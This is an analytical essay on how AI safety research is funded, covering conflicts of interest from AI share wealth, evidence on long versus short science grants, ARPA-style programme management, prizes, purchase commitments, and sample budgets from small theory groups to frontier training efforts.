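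FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The $884 million sale in which the Ford Foundation and its partners took part brought in far more than FTX had paid for its whole stake, and the people managing the bankruptcy sold the rest later in 2024. The money went to FTX's creditors, who had a much better claim to it than any charity did. They included customers whose deposits FTX had misused.

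Even an honest donor can lose a gain this way, because shares that the donor plans to give away but still owns can go to pay the debts of another business. Moskovitz and Tuna avoided that risk by giving their shares away before the listing. An early gift would not have saved FTX's plan, though, because a bankruptcy court can make a charity return money that came from fraud.

### Critics who depend on the share price

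Suppose a safety group finds a serious fault in Anthropic's newest model, and Anthropic's shares fall by 5 per cent when the group publishes the result. At the offering price, Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts would together lose almost 7 billion dollars. Some of the people who lost money might be the group's donors. Even if no donor threatens the group, its staff might soften a conclusion, or spend the year on a fault that Anthropic can easily fix instead of arguing for a pause in AI development, which would lower every AI company's share price.

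Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI companies as "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with the companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which is funded by Coefficient Giving and helped investigate OpenAI's agents. In that case the conflict of interest may have favoured harsher scrutiny rather than softer, because Coefficient Giving's main donors had owned shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. This doesn't make Redwood's findings wrong, but a company could use it to dismiss an unwelcome report.

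People who take money from an AI company don't always stop criticising it. PICO California, a network of community and religious groups, belongs to a coalition that criticises OpenAI. It accepted 450,000 dollars from the OpenAI Foundation with no unusual limits on its advocacy, and its director said it would stay in the coalition and keep asking for more grants. This is mildly encouraging, but a safety group would face a harder test, because publishing evidence that could reduce a foundation's wealth is much harder than asking it to give more.

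A group can reduce the risk by finding several donors, as many effective altruists have tried to do since FTX collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that they had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But ten donors whose wealth is all in Anthropic shares could run short of money in the same week. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so its donation programme could produce more than 2,000 donors. They will disagree about what to fund, but they all depend on the same share price, and most work for the company that a safety group might need to criticise.

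### Selling early and giving up control

Selling some shares early is the most direct way to make funding for safety work less dependent on the share price. Suppose a charity has 100 million dollars in AI shares and spends 10 million a year on safety work. If the shares fall by 80 per cent, it has enough left for two years of grants. If it had first moved 30 million dollars from the shares into safe bonds, it would have 44 million left, enough for more than four years. If the shares tripled instead, selling early would leave it with about 240 million dollars rather than 300 million.

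Giving up that gain weakens the mission hedge, because a charity that sells all its AI shares has no more money when AI advances quickly than when it stalls. A sensible compromise would be to keep enough for several years of grants in safe assets and spread the rest across many AI and chip companies. The charity would still gain from fast progress, and criticising one developer would put much less of its money at risk. Spreading the investments would not reduce that risk for a group that wanted to slow down the whole industry.

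Donors can also hand the choice of grants to people who own no AI shares and don't work for an AI company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a precedent from the 1990s, when non-profit health insurers in California became for-profit companies and had to transfer their charitable assets to independent foundations. One of them, the California Endowment, is governed separately from the company that produced its wealth. Anthropic could do something similar by giving part of its Public Benefit Fund to an outside foundation free to sell the shares.

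A safety group's funding is most secure if the group owns the money itself. If a donor gave a group 50 million dollars in cash and the money earned 4 per cent a year, the group would have 2 million dollars a year to spend, enough for six researchers at 300,000 dollars each. It could publish bad news about any company without losing that income. But the donor would permanently give up control, including the power to stop funding poor research, and many donors would rather make a two-year grant.

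## Matching the source of money to the project

An endowment suits a small group that needs decades to do its work and will never have anything to sell. It is a poor way to pay for one large experiment, because the donor can't take the money back if the experiment fails. Asking four questions about a project rules out most of the wrong funders.

A project initially needs only enough money to reach its first convincing result, meaning one that would persuade an informed sceptic to pay for the next step. A laboratory that will eventually need 100 million dollars, but can produce such a result for 2 million, only has to find 2 million now.

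Whether a funder suits a project depends partly on how long the research will take. A small foundation can easily afford a theorist who costs $300,000 a year, but it is a poor match for the theorist's work if it wants an answer in twelve months and the proof takes six years.

The right source of money depends partly on whether a successful project would produce something to sell. Businesses will pay for a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting their files, but not for a published theorem. Selling the whole company also counts, as when Google bought DeepMind.

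The right funder also depends on how widely the results should be shared. A method for training honest models protects few people if one company keeps it to itself, but other results can do harm once everyone has them. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it can help competitors or foreign governments. Releasing a model is riskier than publishing a paper. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warn that a developer can never take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and that users can remove its safeguards. They suggest releasing models in stages or giving outside researchers controlled access. A laboratory that plans to limit access in these ways should avoid a donor who insists on releasing everything, just as a theory group should avoid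 an investor who insists on secrecy.

| Source | Money before the first result | Usual patience | Must success sell? | Pressure for secrecy or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Up to tens of millions of dollars | One to three years per grant | No | Usually little |
| Governments | Up to a few hundred million | A few years, if priorities don't change | No | Some, for national advantage |
| Rich individuals | Up to about a billion | As long as they stay interested | Only if they want a profit | Depends on one person |
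| Venture funds | A few million, or billions for famous founders | Five to ten years | Yes, to customers or a later buyer | Strong |
| Large technology companies | Billions | No fixed limit | It must help their business | Strong |

The amounts are rough. A project has to fit every entry in the row. A policy study is cheap and quick enough for any of these funders, but a venture fund would still refuse it because nobody would buy the result.

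### Long grants and short grants in biology

The best evidence on whether short grants discourage risky research comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funded scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. Its first review was lenient, and scientists whom HHMI dropped got two more years of money to wind down. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, typically lasted about three years, paid for a particular project and ended abruptly if NIH didn't renew it.

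The economists compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious awards early in their careers and relied on ordinary grants. They chose prize-winners because HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so a comparison with the average NIH grantee would have proved little. They gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled HHMI's choices, then compared how the two groups' output changed after the HHMI appointments.

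The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. We would expect more hits and more flops from people who take bigger risks.

HHMI also gave its scientists prestige and generous budgets, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the longer grants. HHMI may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something important. Even so, a funder of alignment theory should take the result seriously, because theorists also need time to follow an idea that may fail. HHMI's selection would be harder to copy, because it could choose from hundreds of biologists with long records, whereas alignment theory is a young field with few such people.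 High citation counts also don't show that a safety method works.

### Programme managers who stop projects

A long grant that allows for failure largely leaves the scientist to decide when to abandon a bad idea. Agencies that follow the ARPA model, named after the US military agency now called DARPA, give that decision to a programme manager. The manager sets a technical goal, chooses teams to pursue it, and can cut, extend or end their projects.

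ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, made its first awards in the 2010 financial year. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal records to study how its staff managed projects. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early research results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests that staff were mostly cutting weak projects, though losing money may also have weakened some of them.

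The managers also choose unusual projects. An agency that ranks proposals by average score treats one that three reviewers scored 3, 3 and 3 out of 5 the same as one they scored 5, 3 and 1. In separate research, Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA–E's managers tended to fund proposals that divided the reviewers, like the second, with no significant loss in short-term performance. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also credit the managers' authority and active management in an assessment, but add that these don't ensure success.

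ARPA–E has done less well at turning research into businesses. A study led by Anna Goldstein compared 25 start-ups from the agency's first group of awards with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020). The ARPA–E companies patented at twice the rate after their awards, but they did no better than companies that had never applied in sales, stock-market listings, survival or venture money. They did better than applicants ARPA–E had rejected, which may only mean that the agency had turned down the weaker ones.

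David Danielson, ARPA–E's first programme director, objected that the study left out companies that grew from university projects, including the battery maker QuantumScape. Goldstein had excluded them to compare companies that already existed at the time of the awards. Danielson preferred to judge the agency by its biggest successes, and counted three companies worth a total of $8.5 billion, against $3.3 billion in ARPA–E funding. Venture investors measure their funds in a similar way, but taxpayers didn't own the shares, and private investors had also paid for the companies' growth.

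Arunava Majumdar, who first ran the agency, said its job was research, not creating businesses. He thought private money would follow if governments taxed carbon or bought cleaner products, because companies need a market. Clean energy is more like AI safety than like AI in general, because many of the people who benefit pay nothing for it, while more capable AI models have plenty of buyers.

In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was running Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to use mathematics to check that AI systems were safe. ARIA (2025) offered one organisation a grant of £18 million (about $24 million) to develop the machine learning the programme needed. ARIA had to approve the winner's governance, to keep the organisation's decisions in line with the programme's public purpose.

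ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leaders said they now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities soon anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable to them than when the programme began, and they would probably have chosen none of the applicants. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme moved towards tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity.

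A five-year grant on HHMI's terms might have paid for the overtaken work until 2030. The cancellation was also hard on any team that had organised itself around the grant, and a manager who stops projects this readily may scare off people with secure jobs. The ARPA model therefore suits work with a technical goal, where a manager can check progress every few months. The HHMI model fits alignment theory better, because two years without a theorem may mean very little in that field.

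### Prizes, purchase commitments and focused research organisations

A prize pays whoever achieves a stated result. The sponsor doesn't have to pick a team in advance and pays nothing if everybody fails, but the teams need money while they work. If ten equally good teams compete for 10 million dollars, each has at most a 10 per cent chance of winning and can sensibly spend only 1 million, unless winning brings other rewards. In 2004, SpaceShipOne won a 10 million dollar prize for private spaceflight after Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had spent more than 20 million on the craft. The prize attracted Allen's money but could not have replaced it, because it was smaller and came only after the work was done.

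Prizes also need a test that entrants can't pass by cheating. A sponsor could offer a prize for finding faults it had hidden in a model. A prize for "solving alignment" would be impossible to judge, because a system that behaves well in every test may behave badly later.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if somebody develops it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The sponsors could describe what they wanted because such vaccines already existed or were nearly finished. A government could promise to buy AI monitors that catch a specified share of harmful actions in a secret test.

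The sponsor's promise to buy has to be large enough to attract investors. Suppose a company needs 5 million dollars at the start of each of five years, and investors require a return of 25 per cent a year. At the end of the five years, the investors need to get back about 51 million dollars on average. If the company has a 20 per cent chance of success, the purchases must bring in a profit of about 256 million dollars. The sponsor would pay that only one time in five, but its average cost would still be about 51 million dollars, roughly twice the 25 million it would spend on a grant. The extra cost might be worthwhile if investors are much better than the sponsor at choosing companies.

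A purchase commitment fails if the sponsor can't describe the product in advance, or if companies don't believe the sponsor will pay. In AI, the description may also go out of date. A monitor that met a 2026 specification could be useless against the agents of 2030, and the sponsor would have to buy it anyway or break its promise.

A focused research organisation is a team, usually a non-profit, that works on one technical goal for a fixed period, often around five years. It suits projects that need many engineers and produce a shared tool or dataset, which universities seldom reward and companies can't easily sell. The non-profit Convergent Research has launched ten such organisations with hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, according to *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists. The essay reports early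 results including a 27-fold cut in the cost of studying proteins. Its author helped promote the idea from the start, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

The US government has now adopted something similar. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams called X-Labs, which receive money as they reach milestones. After a planning stage worth up to $1.5 million, NSF expects to pay a selected team up to $50 million a year. According to ExecutiveGov, the teams will control their own staffing and intellectual property. The first topics are scientific instruments and quantum systems. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues for 25 such labs in *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, since large projects that use AI in science often don't fit ordinary grants. NSF's money averages $150 million a year,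 enough for only three labs at the maximum rate, or 25 at $6 million each.

Pierre Azoulay, whose study supported long-term funding that tolerates failure, doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent labs, according to FAS. A fixed goal is also a weakness when the field is changing. A focused organisation set up in 2024 to do the work ARIA later cancelled would have had to change its purpose or close. As the end date approaches, the best staff start looking for other jobs, and somebody else has to maintain what the team built.

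### What projects cost in 2026

The budgets below assume that a researcher costs 300,000 dollars a year, including overheads, and that an advanced AI chip rents for 3 dollars an hour. Famous researchers cost many times more, and chip prices vary with the model and the length of the contract.

| Project | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| University team with one of the Alignment Project's largest grants | $1.3 million in total |
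| Five alignment theorists | $1.6 million a year |
| Small laboratory testing a new architecture | $5 million a year |
| X-Lab at the maximum award | $50 million a year |
| Frontier training effort by a new company | $6 billion a year |

The frontier effort costs nearly 4,000 times as much as the theory group, so "AI research" is too broad a category for choosing a funder.

### Five theorists

Five theorists cost 1.5 million dollars a year, and travel, visitors and a little computing cost another 100,000. They might need three years to produce a result that other researchers find convincing. Nobody will pay for the result, and it can't be kept secret because other theorists have to check the proofs.

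The group should start with a donor. A three-year grant would cost $4.8 million, and theorists who don't depend on the same donor would review the group after two years. The largest grant from the Alignment Project would fund the group for about ten months, so it could supplement the donation but not replace it.

If the work goes well, the group should move to a long public grant on HHMI's terms, or to an endowment. At a 4 per cent return, it would take an endowment of 40 million dollars to pay 1.6 million a year. The donor should wait for evidence that outsiders use the work, not just praise from people who already liked the group's approach. For instance, another laboratory might test a prediction from the theory on real models and find that it holds.

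If companies offer to pay for the group's methods during the first grant, the donor was wrong to assume that nobody would buy them, and could leave more of the cost to customers. The donor can also be too tolerant. If the group has changed its question twice in three years and can't explain what it learned from either change, it needed a manager with the power to stop it.

### A new architecture for 25 million dollars

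Suppose a laboratory has an idea for a neural network that it hopes will be as capable as a transformer, the usual design, but easier to understand. It wants $25 million over five years, the same sum Ben Goertzel asked for in 2010, but it can get an early answer for much less if it splits the work.

For the first two years, eight people cost 2.4 million dollars a year and computing costs 600,000 a year, for a total of 6 million. The other 19 million would pay for about twelve people and much more computing over the last three years. If the idea has a 20 per cent chance of passing the early test, and the backers stop if it fails, they will spend 6 + 0.2 × 19 = 9.8 million dollars on average.

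The early test should compare the new network with a transformer at several sizes, because an idea that helps small models may do nothing for large ones. The laboratory could train both designs at three sizes, each using ten times as much computing as the one before. If each of the largest runs takes 100,000 chip-hours, it costs $300,000, and all six runs cost $666,000. That leaves about half of the two-year computing budget of $1.2 million for runs that go wrong.

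Suppose the new design needs a third as much computing as the transformer to reach the same score at the smallest size, half as much at the middle size and nine-tenths as much at the largest. Its advantage is disappearing as size increases, and the backers should stop funding it unless the design is clearly easier to understand. If the fractions are instead two-thirds, a half and a third, the advantage is growing, and the laboratory has evidence to show investors.

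The best first source is a rich individual who can judge the science. Such a person can afford six million dollars, can decide within weeks and doesn't need a product. The next funder should be a venture fund or a large technology company, since a better architecture would have eager buyers. Before they invest, an outside team should repeat the largest comparison and test whether people can understand the new network better. Without the second test, the laboratory may raise money for a faster kind of AI that is no easier to understand, even though making AI easier to understand was the reason for building it.

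If several venture funds were already competing to pay for the first two years, the patron's money mostly replaced theirs. If the advantage appears only in models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a small laboratory was the wrong plan, and the team needed a partner with a data centre. ARIA's cancelled grant shows that a government could also fund a project of this size, if the team can wait for a competition and accept the conditions.

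### A frontier training effort

A new company that wants to train one of the world's most capable models might rent 200,000 chips for a year for about $5.3 billion. Five hundred staff at $1 million each would add $500 million, and data, security and outside testing might add $200 million. The total would be about $6 billion a year. Even this may be too little to keep up. When Anthropic went public, it had $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due within a year, though much of the computing this pays for serves customers.

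Philanthropists and governments can't meet this cost at the rates they have paid so far. The Canadian and German money for LawZero would last about two weeks, and the billion dollars that Jed McCaleb has promised for AGI research over ten years would last two months. The company therefore has to raise its first money from a large technology company that sells computing, probably alongside venture funds, as Safe Superintelligence did. If the project succeeded, its product would sell very well, so the fourth question is the difficult one. A company that means to hold back a dangerous model should secure that right in writing, along with control of its board, before it accepts the first billion dollars.

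Once sales can pay for a good part of the next model, funding should come from customers, and later from stock-market investors. If the next model costs 18 billion dollars to train and sales leave 2 billion after the cost of serving customers, outsiders must supply the other 16 billion and can demand new terms. If sales leave 15 billion, the company needs only 3 billion from outsiders and can turn down an investor who wants faster releases.

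The technology company could prove to be the wrong partner if it threatens to withhold chips unless the founders' company releases a model early, or if the founders' company shortens a safety test because a payment is due. A more basic test applies to founders who say they need a frontier model to do safety research. If, after two years, their useful safety results all came from experiments that a small laboratory could have run on somebody else's model, the 12 billion dollars paid for another competitor in the race and very little extra safety.

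### Why funders follow one another

A new idea often passes from donors to angels, then to venture funds or large companies, because each stage of research changes the odds for the next funder. At the start, a project might have a 1 per cent chance of paying off in fifteen years. A fund that requires a return of 25 per cent a year would need a success to return 2,842 times its stake. If a gift pays for an experiment that raises the chance to 10 per cent and shortens the wait to ten years, the required multiple falls to 93. If an angel then pays for a prototype that raises the chance to 50 per cent, with five years to go, the multiple falls to about 6 and the fund may well invest. NSF is planning for such a handover when it says that X-Labs should develop technology until it is "ready for private investment".

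A group that moves from gifts to angel investors usually starts to keep its newest methods private, because it would have little to sell if it published everything. Donors may also feel cheated, as Elon Musk did, when private shareholders profit from research that gifts paid for. Donors can reduce the problem by requiring the group to publish what their gift paid for before it sells any shares. A recoverable grant would at least return the money for use elsewhere.

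When a venture fund invests alongside angel investors, the project gains a deadline that may cut short its safety tests. The fund can also use its board seat to argue for the version that will sell soonest over a safer version that would be ready a year later.

Selling to a large company frees a research team from raising money and can give it far more computing power, but the buyer then decides what the technology is for. DeepMind's founders got the resources they wanted from Google, but they also wanted independence and tried for years to get it without success.

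Small losses at each handover add up. If managers move a fifth of the people still working on the original question to something the new funder wants at each of three handovers, then of every 100 researchers, 80 remain after the first, 64 after the second and 51 after the third. If the laboratory has grown so much by then that 51 per cent of its staff is more people than it started with, the handovers were probably worth it. If it has not grown, about half as many people are working on the question as when the donor paid for the first experiment.

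Some projects should leave the sequence early or never enter it. Jeff Hawkins's brain research spent two decades inside Numenta before moving to a non-profit, where it no longer competes with customers for the staff's time. Many of ARPA–E's companies, by contrast, had good technology but no next funder. A donor who pays for the first stage of a safety project should therefore ask at the start who will pay for the second, and keep some money back in case only donors will fund it.
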